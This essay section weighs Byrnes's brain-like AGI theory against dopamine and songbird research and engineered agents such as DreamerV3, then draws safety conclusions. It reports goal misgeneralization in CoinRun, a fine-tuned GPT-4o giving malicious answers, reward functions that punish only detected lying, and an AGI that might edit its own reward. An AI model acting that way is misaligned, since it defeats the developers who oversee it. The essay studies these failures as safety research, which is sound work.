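Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, tested a cue that had never come before any reward, unlike the lever in the salt experiment, which had come before the salt. They first played pairs of sounds to 14 rats, without food, so that the rats learned that sound A leads to sound B and sound C leads to sound D. Later, B came with food and D didn't. When the researchers then played A and C again, the rats spent more time at the food cup during A than during C.

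A stored-value rule gives A a value of 0 because nothing good has ever followed it. An agent with a world model can instead work out A's value from what A predicts, as the child in the cake example did for putting on shoes on a Sunday.

The dopamine neurons' firing matched the second calculation. Sadacca and colleagues recorded from 52 cells whose firing patterns suggested they were dopamine neurons. These cells fired more to A than to C, although the rats had heard both equally often. The more a cell's firing differed between B and D, the more it tended to differ between A and C, so the same signal seems to carry both the inferred value and the directly learned one.

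Another possible explanation is that B reminded the rats of A when it came with food, and A may have gained some value of its own through that memory. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested this by checking whether rats would work to hear the sound. The rats worked for a cue that had come directly before food, and for a cue that had come before a food cue that already had value, but not for a sound like A. So the brain seems to work out A's value when it is needed, without storing it.

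This counts against any theory in which value signals follow only fixed sensory cues, one of the ways Byrnes's third inference could have failed. But it also raises a puzzle for him, because if thinking of A brings food to mind, and the thought of food has a high value, the rats should have been willing to do something to hear A. He could answer that the food was too many steps away, which is plausible but would need its own test.

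Dopamine may also help build the world model. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum during a similar task. Dopamine release followed errors in predicting both the neutral sounds and food. In an earlier experiment, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, artificial bursts of dopamine helped rats learn that a cue leads to another event but did not make them willing to work for that cue.

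A burst of dopamine isn't always a sign of reward. An experimenter who finds one in response to an abstract idea can't assume that the animal values the idea, because the idea might just be surprising.

### More than one teacher

Byrnes's theory needs a separate teaching signal for each Thought Assessor. The clearest example comes from fruit flies. Their mushroom body has about 20 types of dopamine neuron, and each type sends signals to its own section or sections. Some types respond to sugar, others to water when the fly is thirsty, and others to electric shocks. The dopamine in each section can then train that section's output neurons to steer the fly toward or away from particular smells. This is close to what Byrnes proposes, though flies use it for smells and other simple cues, not for concepts such as debt.

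Dopamine gives songbirds a teaching signal for practice. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues sometimes played a burst of noise over one syllable of an adult zebra finch's song. Certain dopamine neurons fired less after a spoiled syllable and more when an often-spoiled syllable was left undisturbed. No food or mate was involved. In 2025 Gadagkar's laboratory reported that dopamine in young finches rises when they sing a syllable closer to its eventual adult form, and that these rises predict how the song will change. A second group reported that year that dopamine tracks the quality of young birds' practice.

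The zebra finch resembles Byrnes's invented bird, whose brainstem has an inborn standard for good song, except that a young finch copies its father and so has to learn the standard before it can practise. A region of the finch's brain that resembles the auditory cortex sends signals to the dopamine neurons and probably helps to compare the finch's song with its memory of its father's.

This fits the theory if the genome specifies when to memorise a song, which kinds of song to prefer and what to do with the comparison. But the genome doesn't contain the tune the bird judges its singing against. Zebra finches would therefore refute the innate reward claim if it meant that the brainstem holds a complete description of every goal.

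Some dopamine signals don't seem to involve reward. Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. In a 2025 paper they showed that dopamine at the tail end of the striatum signals an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the mouse does and what it usually does in that situation. This error doesn't depend on the size of the reward. If a mouse has turned left half the time after a sound and turns left again, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it turns left nine times in ten, the error for turning left is only 0.1.

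Such a signal strengthens whatever the animal already does, so it can turn a choice into a habit. It can't pick out good choices by itself, and the team's model needed an ordinary reward signal to get the mouse started. The habit still originates in reward, but it could persist after the reward has gone. That makes Byrnes's strong claim, that all desires come directly or indirectly from innate reward, harder to test, because an indirect route from reward to desire can include a stage where reward plays no part.

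### The dispute over prediction error

A more basic challenge concerns the standard view that dopamine signals reward-prediction error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue that dopamine instead marks events whose causes are worth learning. On their account, an animal learns backwards, by looking back from a reward to what came before it, rather than forwards, from how often a cue leads to reward.

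Suppose an animal hears a tone ten times an hour and gets sugar water after each one, but at no other time. The forward probability, that a reward follows a tone, is 1, and so is the backward probability, that a tone came before a reward. If the experimenter adds 30 rewards an hour without a tone, the forward probability stays at 1 but the backward probability falls to 10 in 40, or 0.25. In the new theory, the animal compares the backward probability with how common the tone is in general, and can use Bayes' rule to turn the result into a forward prediction.

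Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests on mice for which the two theories predict different results. In the first, mice that had never tasted sugar water got drops of it at random, about every 12 seconds. Their dopamine response grew with experience, although they drank eagerly from the start. On the standard view, the first drops should produce the most dopamine because they are the least expected. Drops that came after a longer wait also produced more dopamine, whereas on the standard view an early reward should be more surprising.

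In other tests, the dopamine response to a tone appeared long before the mice began to lick in expectation of a reward. It persisted long after the tone had stopped predicting anything and the mice had stopped licking. When a second tone sounded before the first tone's reward had arrived, dopamine rose slightly, whereas the simplest version of the standard theory predicts a fall.

Defenders of the standard view replied with an experiment. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) reports that adding unannounced rewards reduced both licking and the dopamine response to a cue, but that adding the same rewards after a second cue reduced neither. The backward theory seems to predict a reduction in both cases, because the original cue comes before a smaller share of the rewards.

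The standard theory can explain the difference if the time between trials has a value of its own. If we ignore discounting, the error when the cue appears is the cue's value minus the background value. If the cue is worth 0.8 and the background 0, the error is 0.8. Unannounced rewards might raise the background value to 0.5, which cuts the error to 0.3. If a second cue announces the extra rewards, most of their value is attributed to that cue and the background value stays low.

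*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the backward theory by arguing that an animal may come to treat two cues for the same reward as equivalent. Some cue then still comes before every reward, which protects the original cue. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* applies the standard theory to a similar experiment and argues that brief bursts of dopamine prompt behaviour directly as well as teaching it. If so, a change in licking doesn't reflect learning alone.

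In February 2026, Burke, Taylor and colleagues in Jeong's group published *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, in which they paired a tone with sugar water for two groups of mice. Mice with a minute between trials needed about 94 trials to learn, and those with ten minutes needed about 9. The total training time was roughly the same, so the first group had apparently learned nothing extra from nine-tenths of its trials. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared in about a tenth as many trials in the ten-minute group.

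In the rule from the cake example, the learning rate α would have to grow in proportion to the time between rewards. The standard theory allows this but doesn't predict it, whereas Burke and colleagues derive it from the backward theory. The evidence hasn't settled which theory is right. The backward theory explains more of the odd timing results, while the standard theory explains the effect of announced rewards more simply. Each can also explain the other's best result with an added assumption about how animals represent cues or the time between them.

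All three of Byrnes's inferences would still hold if Jeong and colleagues were right. Their model assumes that some stimuli are innately meaningful, so it still needs innate reward. In the model, the animal builds a map of what causes what, which is a learned world model, and learned events can acquire importance through their place in that map. The arithmetic for δ and V would be wrong, along with any detail of Byrnes's theory that relies on dopamine to carry that particular error.

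If the backward theory is right, learned values might be harder to erase than the standard rule implies. Under that rule, enough disappointing tastes bring the cake's value to 0. In the backward theory, the memory that a tone used to come before reward doesn't change while the animal gets no rewards to compare it with.

### The recording nobody has made

Nobody has yet recorded a Thought Assessor for an abstract social concept and traced it to the innate signal that trained it. The hypothalamic recordings cover drives with simple triggers, and the dopamine recordings cover learned values for food and drink. Byrnes's account of shame, admiration and the sting of Rita's remark requires an innate drive and a learned value in the same circuit.

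A first attempt could use the need for company in mice, because the hypothalamic cells that become active when isolated mice rejoin others are already a candidate for the innate trainer. The learned concept should be one that no sensory cell could detect. For example, a mouse could smell two odours in a row and learn that a companion will arrive if the odours differ but not if they match. Each odour would appear equally often in both kinds of pair, so only the relation between them would predict company.

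The experiment would then go as follows.

1. Find cells in the amygdala, the lateral septum or the nucleus accumbens that receive input from the cortex, receive a signal from the trainer and connect back to the hypothalamus. Byrnes expects the predictors to be in such places.
2. Record from these cells throughout training. They should ignore the odour pairs at first and later respond to differing pairs, before the companion arrives.
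3. In a second group of mice, silence the trainer each time the companion arrives. These mice would have the same experiences and could learn the same rule, but the predictor cells should not start to respond.
4. In a third group, switch the trainer on after matching pairs, with no companion present. The cells should come to respond to matching pairs instead.
5. In trained mice, silence the predictor cells. The hypothalamus should stop responding to the odours but still respond to a real companion's touch.

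The learning rule from the laughter example implies that the cells' prediction should climb towards 1 over repeated pairings if the trainer is active, and stay at 0 if it is silent.

The researchers would also have to train some mice with food in place of the companion. If the same cells responded equally to signs of food, they would be carrying a general value signal rather than a prediction about company. The researchers should also specify, before they begin, which signal they expect to train the predictor cells. Byrnes allows for hundreds of steering signals, so if the cells learned normally while one candidate signal was silent, he could propose another.

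Even a clear positive result would concern a mouse's expectation of company, which is much simpler than shame. Monkeys would allow a more demanding test, because they can learn who outranks whom by watching others, and a single picture of a monkey's face doesn't reveal its rank. Experimenters would need to find cells that respond to a newly learned rank and show that these cells don't respond to it if a particular part of the hypothalamus is silenced during learning.

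Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the human amygdala to find the source of epileptic seizures, and those electrodes might pick up cells that respond to an insult. Such a recording could reveal a possible predictor but not establish what had trained it, because nobody could ethically silence a patient's hypothalamus over the years when they were learning what an insult is.

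## What engineered model-based agents show

Engineers routinely run experiments on artificial agents that would be unethical on a patient. They can give an agent any reward, or wipe its world model and train it again. Such agents show what a design with a fixed reward, a learned world model and learned values does. They can't show that the brain has this design, because different designs can produce the same behavior.

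Engineered model-based agents can still affect the argument. If the design works, that answers critics who doubt that a system with random starting weights could ever become competent. If it fails in a consistent way, Byrnes should expect similar mistakes in animals or explain why animals avoid them.

### How DreamerV3 learns

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe DreamerV3, a model-based agent, in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The agent consists of three neural networks that learn together in a repeating cycle: a world model, a critic that estimates value and an actor that chooses actions.

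1. The agent plays a game and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
2. The world model compresses each image, along with a memory of earlier ones, into a set of numbers known as a latent state. It learns by reconstructing the image from these numbers and by predicting the next latent state, the reward and whether the game will continue.
3. Starting from a stored moment, the world model and the actor generate an imagined future of 16 steps, made of latent states instead of images.
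4. The critic learns to predict how much reward will follow each state.
5. The actor becomes more likely to choose actions that did better than the critic predicted, and less likely to choose those that did worse.

If we ignore the end of the game, the critic learns to predict

R = r + γ[(1 − λ)V(z′) + λR′]

Here R′ is the same quantity one step later, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the formula reduces to r + γV(z′), which is the target in the cake example. A higher λ gives more weight to the imagined rewards and less to the critic's estimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets λ to 0.95 in its example code. DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997, so a reward of 1 counts as about 0.95 if it is 16 steps away and about 0.05 if it is 1,000 steps away. Because the imagined futures stop after 16 steps, anything later can affect the actor only through the critic.

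DreamerV3 performed well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. In the video game Minecraft, it learned to collect diamonds without human examples. Collecting a diamond requires obtaining a sequence of 12 items and takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 found diamonds in every training run within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time.

Hafner and colleagues also tested which learning signals the world model needs. In some agents they stopped reward and value predictions from shaping the latent states, and in others they stopped image reconstruction from doing so. Performance depended mostly on image reconstruction. This resembles Byrnes's division of labour, in which knowledge comes from prediction and aims come from reward. Reconstructing images may not be essential, since Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) presents a variant, Dreamer-CDP, that learns its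 world model without doing so.

### Where the match with Byrnes's account fails

A later agent, Dreamer 4, never plays Minecraft during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first trained its world model on 2,541 hours of people playing the game. The agent then learned to copy the players' actions and to predict the rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, it improved by reinforcement learning inside its world model. It found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 test games, each an hour long.

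| Inference | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Innate reward | The game computes the reward by a fixed rule, which the agent learns to predict | A learned predictor supplies the reward, after training on labelled events in people's games |
| Learned world model | Starts untrained and keeps learning as the agent plays | Starts untrained and learns from people's games, but stays frozen during reinforcement learning |
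| Concept-attached value | One critic attaches value to latent states | One network attaches value to latent states, depending on which task the agent has been given |

The most important difference between the Dreamer agents and the brain is in the reward. Minecraft's program keeps track of what the player is carrying, so a programmer can write a reward that refers directly to diamonds. On Byrnes's account, the genome can't refer to debt or friendship in this way. The Dreamer agents show that value can spread from a reward to learned states, but they avoid the symbol grounding problem.

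The robots in *Dream to Remember* (2026) come a little closer. For each task, a small network learns from demonstrations to recognise latent states in which the robot has finished the task. The researchers then freeze this network, and its output of 1 or 0 becomes the reward during imagined practice. Like a Thought Assessor, the network learns from a teaching signal and then replaces that signal. But the signal came from people who already had the concept of a finished task.

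Dreamer's single critic would also do badly in the experiment where rats suddenly wanted salt. An agent that had learned to avoid the salt lever would still avoid it when first short of salt, because its critic estimates only total reward and doesn't predict salt separately. Planning ahead wouldn't help, since the learned reward predictor would still predict low reward. Byrnes's account relies on a separate prediction of salt, so his brain-like AGI would need a kind of value learning that DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 lack.

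### An agent with nothing to gain

In his announcement of the revised series, Byrnes writes that if the reward were always 0 for MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice.

This is true by construction, or very nearly, so nobody needs to run the experiment. DreamerV3's published equations show why. The actor learns from the difference between R and V, plus a small bonus for varying its actions. The reward predictor and the critic both start with an output of 0. If the game never gives a reward, R and V stay at 0 whatever the agent does, and so does their difference. Only the bonus is left, and it pushes the actor towards random choices. The world model still learns to predict images, so the agent learns something about its world without coming to prefer any part of it.

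MuZero is a weaker example than DreamerV3 because its model learns mainly from rewards and values. Without rewards, it would have almost nothing to learn, so it wouldn't learn a concept such as justice. A chance bias in its behavior might also persist, since nothing in its training would correct it.

Given this argument, anyone who thinks reasoning creates new ultimate aims needs to say what mechanism would do it. But the argument depends on an algorithm in which only reward can make one action preferable to another. Pessoa could accept every step of the calculation and still deny that the brain works this way. Programmers can reward an agent for finding surprises, and it will then explore without any reward from the game. Byrnes would count the reward for surprises as innate too, since the programmer wrote it.

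By contrast, Dreamer 4 would probably still chop down trees and make tools with a reward of 0, because it begins by copying people and its later training discourages it from straying far from what it copied. Another agent in Hafner and colleagues' study learned Minecraft only by copying human play, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of its games. An agent can therefore learn to pursue a goal competently without being rewarded for it, as long as it has goal-directed behaviour to copy.

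### The coin, the cheese and the red cross

Much of the evidence about what agents come to value is from model-free agents. The three main experiments all used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an actor and a critic directly from experience without learning a separate world model.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The researchers use "goal misgeneralization" for failures in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

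The critic made a related mistake. It gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent passed through all 114 times it got there. So the critic had attached value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although the reward came from the coin. If brains have a similar split, a recording of an animal's value signal could mislead an experimenter about what the animal will do.

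Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. The reward rule was the same throughout, so the agents' experience determined what they pursued. Byrnes's account allows for this, as in his explanation of geese that follow a boot.

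In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) examined the neural network of an agent that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in the top right-hand part of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top right-hand corner. The team found 11 channels in the network that tracked the position of the cheese, and replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

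Changing a single activation, out of 32,768 in that part of the network, could often send the agent to a spot with no cheese. This didn't work for every spot, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect. Nobody could have predicted before training which channels would represent cheese. This is a small-scale version of Turner's argument about the genome, but a piece of cheese on a screen is much closer to a sensory cue than debt is. The edits also changed activations in the network that chooses actions, so they don't show that a learned value had attached to the cheese.

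In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how such preferences build up. They trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of those agents to reach a second object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Most preferences were consistent. Object scores based on some of the choices correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward.

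Their mathematical model helps to explain this. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the sum reaches a target, say 2. Training on a red cross gives "red" a value of 1 and "cross" a value of 1. If the next goal is a red diamond, it starts with a value of 1 because it is red. Training splits the missing 1 equally, raising "red" to 1.5 and "diamond" to 0.5. The agent now values the red diamond at 2 and the red cross at 2.5, even though the cross is no longer rewarded. If the two stages had come in the opposite order, the agent would prefer the diamond, so predicting an agent's values requires knowing its training history as well as its rewards.

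### Does it matter that these agents were model-free?

The line between model-free and model-based agents is blurred. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use "world model" so loosely that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can reliably achieve long enough sequences of goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model of its surroundings. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that learn values for a sufficiently rich set of goals.

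These results don't imply that the CoinRun agent had a world model, because it trained on only one goal and the proof guarantees almost nothing about agents that can't pursue several goals in sequence. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a PPO agent in the survival game Crafter. The researchers changed only one thing in a scene and recorded how the critic's estimate changed. They concluded that after long training the critic contained an implicit model of the game.

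Researchers don't seem to have repeated the coin experiment with an agent like DreamerV3. A world model alone probably wouldn't prevent the mistake. If the coin and the end wall always appear together, the agent can't learn from its data which one brings the reward, however well it predicts the images.

### Values learned from text

Critics can base a more serious objection to Byrnes on language models than on agents that play Minecraft. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and this training gives them the ability to talk and act as if they cared about fairness or honesty. No programmer wrote a separate reward for each of these apparent values. A critic can therefore argue that an AI could get human values from human data, without anything like a hypothalamus.

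Narrow training can also change these apparent values broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained code with security flaws without saying so. The model then gave malicious or anti-human answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, so it had apparently learned something closer to "be harmful" than "write bad code". This didn't happen when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a class on security.

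In a second study, published that December, members of the same group trained a model to use outdated names for birds. The model began answering unrelated questions as if it were still the 19th century. Brown and Young cite both studies as examples of how further training can change a model in unexpected ways, and say researchers still can't predict how such behaviour arises.

These results support the idea that training can attach a tendency to a learned concept, which then affects behaviour in situations the training never covered. They also show that this can happen without reward, since the models only had examples to copy. But they don't show where aims originally come from, because people wrote the training text, and on Byrnes's account those people got their aims from innate reward.

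Byrnes replies that language models and brain-like AGI are profoundly different classes of algorithm, so we can't draw conclusions about one from the other. When a language model predicts the next word, that prediction becomes its output. He thinks nothing in biology works this way. If you predict that a friend is about to sneeze, the prediction doesn't make you sneeze. A child who copies an adult has to want to, or have some other process that turns watching into doing. This is a good reply as a point about brains.

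His statements about what language models can't do have held up less well. In January 2026 he wrote that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation, and that, unlike human societies, they can't really figure things out beyond what people already know. By late 2026, AI systems built on language models had solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. It is hard to say these systems stayed within what people already knew, even if they can't do everything a society can.

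In a more modest example, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various games and control tasks (*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*). Codex worked out how each one behaved and wrote a program to play it. These programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far less experience, and some worked without any trial and error.

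The tasks were well-known benchmarks, so the model's training data may have included ways to solve them. The source code also contained the reward rule, so Codex could read what it was supposed to achieve, whereas an animal cannot read the reward rules in its own hypothalamus. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can work out how to reach a stated goal, but it does not show how an agent gets a goal that nobody has stated.

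Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, using people's ratings and tasks whose answers a program can check. The models' knowledge comes mostly from text, but developers choose the rewards, so the models are closer to Byrnes's design than a pure imitator would be. This weakens his claim that the two classes are entirely separate and makes it harder to use a finished model as evidence that values come from text alone.

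Two of his other claims are harder to check. He wrote that the models of the time fell comically short of being able to found a company and grow it, over years and with no human help, to a billion dollars in annual revenue. No model released since has been around long enough to test this. He also says that language models can't invent language unless their training data already contains it. Testing that would require training similar networks without any text, and the result would apply more to those networks than to the models people use.

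### Matched agents

A better experiment would train copies of a Dreamer-type agent that differ in only one part. It could use the task from the proposed experiment on mice and company, with two lamps in place of the two odours. The agent lives in a simulated house with some food and a companion. The lamps, which are in the hall, differ in colour when the companion is in the next room and match when it isn't.

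The reward comes from a simple sensor that responds to a warm touch. Unlike a Minecraft reward, which can refer to diamonds, this reward rule must not refer to the companion or the lamps. The agent also has simulated hunger, which determines how rewarding food is.

An experiment to check for the coin mistake would place the companion on a blue rug in almost all training levels and put the rug somewhere else in almost all test levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formally defines such a change, based on the share of levels that separate the true goal from a proxy. That share should be close to 0 in training and close to 1 in the test.

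| Version of the agent | What Byrnes should expect | What a rival should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: touch reward, untrained world model, one critic | It learns to enter the next room when the lamps differ | Believers in innate content: the same, but only after far more practice than an animal needs |
| Reward always 0 | It has no stable aim | Anyone who thinks prediction alone creates aims: it develops a stable aim |
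| Reward for food only | It ignores the companion and uses the lamps only if they predict food | The same |
| World model pretrained on videos of the house | It learns faster but ends up with similar aims | Believers in innate content: it learns much faster and is less likely to confuse the companion with the rug |
| Separate predictors for touch and food, with a fixed rule that weighs them by current need | When it is very hungry for the first time, it switches to food at once, while the standard agent needs more practice | Believers in stored value: both agents need more practice |
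| Reward always 0, but trained to copy a player who seeks the companion | It seeks the companion in familiar situations but fails when it has to find a new way | Anyone who thinks imitation can supply values: it finds new ways too |

The version with no reward and nothing to copy would mostly check that the program works, since its equations already imply the answer. The pretrained version would measure how much pretraining helps, which matters for Zador's argument, but it couldn't show that evolution has pretrained the cortex. The last two versions are more informative because their results aren't obvious in advance. The one with separate predictors would test the part of Byrnes's theory that the Dreamer agents leave out, and the imitator would test his claim that copying has limits.

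The researchers could also use Mini's method. While the lamps match, they would replace the part of the latent state that represents the lamps with activity recorded when the lamps differed. If the touch predictor's output rose and the agent went to the next room, the value would have attached to the relation between the lamps. Brown and Young trained each of their agents only once, but this experiment would need many training runs for each version, because a chance event early in training could give an agent a lasting preference for rugs.

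Byrnes's case would suffer most if the world model represented the lamps correctly but the touch predictor never learned to use that representation, even after long training with the teaching signal he specifies. His solution to the symbol grounding problem would then have failed in a simple house with one companion, and he would have to explain how it could work for an emotion like shame.

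## Which findings would change safety conclusions and which only the anatomy

Some of Byrnes's advice to AI developers follows from how reinforcement learning works and would still apply after almost any discovery about the brain. Other parts depend on one or two claims about the brain's wiring. Byrnes is therefore too harsh when he writes in *Conclusion*, the last post of his series, that readers should throw out everything he builds on his neuroscience if it is wrong.

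### Four conclusions about safety

Developers of a brain-like AGI would have to choose a reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses AlphaZero, a program that mastered several board games, to show how much depends on that choice. With training, AlphaZero gets better at winning if the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and better at losing if a programmer swaps the signs.

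Byrnes infers that an AGI won't care about people unless something in its design makes it care. In *Two subsystems* he separates the drives that general intelligence needs from those it can do without. He thinks an AGI would need curiosity, at least early in training, but not social instincts, partly because he has known high-functioning sociopaths who seemed to lack some of those instincts and still understood the world well.

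As it stands, this conclusion is nearly impossible to refute, because every motive an agent has must come from its design somehow. A refutable version would be that an agent rewarded only for its own task or needs won't come to care about others for their own sake.

Giving an AGI a particular goal is a separate difficulty. A developer may want an AGI to cure Alzheimer's disease, but on Byrnes's account the developer can't write code that refers to that idea, because it is somewhere in a huge, unlabeled learned world model or isn't there yet. The genome likewise can't refer to the idea of having many descendants, which some people never form.

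Even a well-chosen reward may generalize in a way nobody intended. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, since the reward function can respond only to lies it detects. In *Reward Function Design*, a companion post, Byrnes distinguishes this kind of failure, in which the reward function reinforces the wrong behavior, from goal misgeneralization, in which the learned values differ from what the reward function reinforces. He argues in his announcement of the revised series that an agent uses the same ability to find clever solutions and loopholes, so developers can't get the solutions without the loopholes.

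His clearest example of goal misgeneralization is a person who refuses to try an addictive drug because they have learned to dislike the idea of addiction, even though the drug would produce a high innate reward. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram to change how their bodies respond to alcohol. This is admirable in a person, but an AGI that could act against its reward function, or edit it, would be much harder to predict.

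The remaining conclusion is more hopeful. Byrnes thinks that compassion, guilt and the wish for approval depend on a limited set of fairly simple innate circuits, which researchers could understand and copy into an AGI's reward function. He rates this research five stars out of five. Of the four conclusions, this one depends most on how the brain works.

### Findings that would change very little

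If the medial amygdala turned out to be innate, Byrnes would have to revise his account of the anatomy, but all four conclusions would still hold. Researchers who wanted to copy social instincts would have one more small nucleus to examine.

A discovery that dopamine doesn't carry reward-prediction error would upset many neuroscientists, but it would change little of the safety argument. Byrnes treats how the brain learns from reward and what it finds rewarding as separate questions. An experimenter can use cheese and electric shocks to study how rats learn without knowing what else rats like or fear. Similarly, a new theory of learning wouldn't change the list of innate rewards.

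A new theory of how animals learn from reward could change what we expect about how values generalize. If animals learn backwards from a reward to its causes, they may keep old values after the rewards stop, and a machine that learned the same way might too. The need to choose a reward would be in doubt only if the new theory left out innately meaningful events, and the leading alternative includes them.

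A partly pre-wired visual cortex would refute Byrnes's claim that the whole cortex learns from scratch. But it wouldn't help a developer specify an AGI's goal, because the pre-wired features would be things like edges and moving blobs, which nobody wants an AGI to pursue. Turner's version of the argument would be unaffected, because it requires only that the genome can't specify where the brain will represent a concept like debt.

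Evidence that the cortex owes much of its ability to inherited content would change forecasts of when AGI will arrive more than safety conclusions. Byrnes thinks people could build brain-like AGI within a decade or two, partly because a learning algorithm is much simpler than the things it learns. If the cortex relies heavily on inherited content, engineers would have to copy that content or make up for it with extra training. That might give developers longer to prepare for the same safety problems.

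### A social concept wired to reward

A more serious discovery would be a type of cortical neuron that the genome ties to both reward and a social concept, such as another animal's distress. This would weaken Byrnes's conclusion about pointing at goals.

If an animal brain were found to start with a built-in concept, tie a value to it, and learn everything else around it, developers would have a reason to put more effort into building an AGI the same way. Byrnes considers starting an AGI from a large, readable store of knowledge such as Cyc, a database with hundreds of thousands of labelled concepts, but he isn't sure this is possible.

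But evolution can install only concepts that stay useful for a very long time, and a cure for Alzheimer's isn't one of them. An installed concept may also not clearly apply in unusual cases. Byrnes asks whether it is "helpful" to talk a religious fundamentalist out of a false belief. The act fits some of what people associate with helping and conflicts with the rest, and connecting the concept directly to reward wouldn't resolve that conflict.

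The conclusion about generalization would therefore stand. Researchers could still hope to copy social instincts, since the new neurons would be innate too, but they would miss some of what they needed if they mapped only the hypothalamus and brainstem.

### Whether care can arise by itself

The two findings that could most weaken the case both concern prosocial values, which lead an animal or agent to help others. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023) gives a reason to expect such values even from a selfish reward function. An agent can't experience every possible situation, so it has to learn a model that predicts reward in new ones. Its world model probably represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, because storing every concept separately for oneself and for others would need at least twice the storage and data. The reward model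 may then treat another's pain as bad.

Millidge predicts that nearly all mammals show some empathy, and more towards those who resemble them. He mentions rats that won't pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat. Byrnes could explain this behavior with an innate social drive, so it isn't evidence for one view over the other.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that an agent would soon unlearn this kind of empathy. The rule from the laughter example shows how. When someone hugs a baby, the baby's concepts "hug" and "me" are active, and the reward is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, one hug gives each concept a weight of 0.5. The baby then sees someone else get a hug. "Hug" and "someone else" are active, so the predicted reward is 0.5, but no reward comes. The weight for "hug" falls to 0.25 and the weight for "someone else" falls to −0.25, so the prediction becomes 0.

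When the baby is next hugged, the weight for "hug" rises to 0.375, so the prediction for someone else's hug goes back up, but only to 0.125. After the baby sees one more hug and receives another, that prediction is about 0.03.

This reply assumes that learning continues and that the agent gains nothing from other people's happiness. A commenter on the post questioned the second assumption, because a child in a very social species usually does better when the people around it do well. Byrnes answered that people readily drop childhood rules that no longer apply, such as the rule against driving a car. The commenter replied that being nice still benefits people in adulthood. That seems right for most people, but an AGI might one day gain nothing from people's welfare, so a developer could hardly rely on kindness that lasts only while it benefits the agent.

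Millidge and Byrnes also disagree about people who lack empathy. Millidge says psychopaths usually have other problems, such as blunted emotions and reckless risk-taking. If a lack of empathy always came with wider damage, that would support his idea that empathy is a by-product of the whole design. Byrnes's high-functioning acquaintances who lack empathy suggest otherwise, though they are only a few people he happened to know.

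### What engineered agents have done so far

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents, only one of which had access to food. Each agent's energy was either high or low. At every step, the agent with food could eat or pass food to its partner. That agent's drive was −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when its energy was low and −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when it was high. Its reward was the fall in this drive.

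Agents that cared only about their own energy rarely passed any food, and letting them observe the partner's energy made little difference. The agents shared food when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to their own. Ignoring a scaling constant, feeding a hungry partner then gave the agent a reward of 0.5 × (3.00 − 0.05), or about 1.47, instead of zero.

In another experiment, the agents couldn't observe the partner's energy directly. They learned to infer their own energy from their own outward expressions, then applied this to the partner's expressions. The agents had a built-in drive to help but had to learn when help was needed. This is close to Byrnes's idea of an innate reward rule with learned predictions among its inputs.

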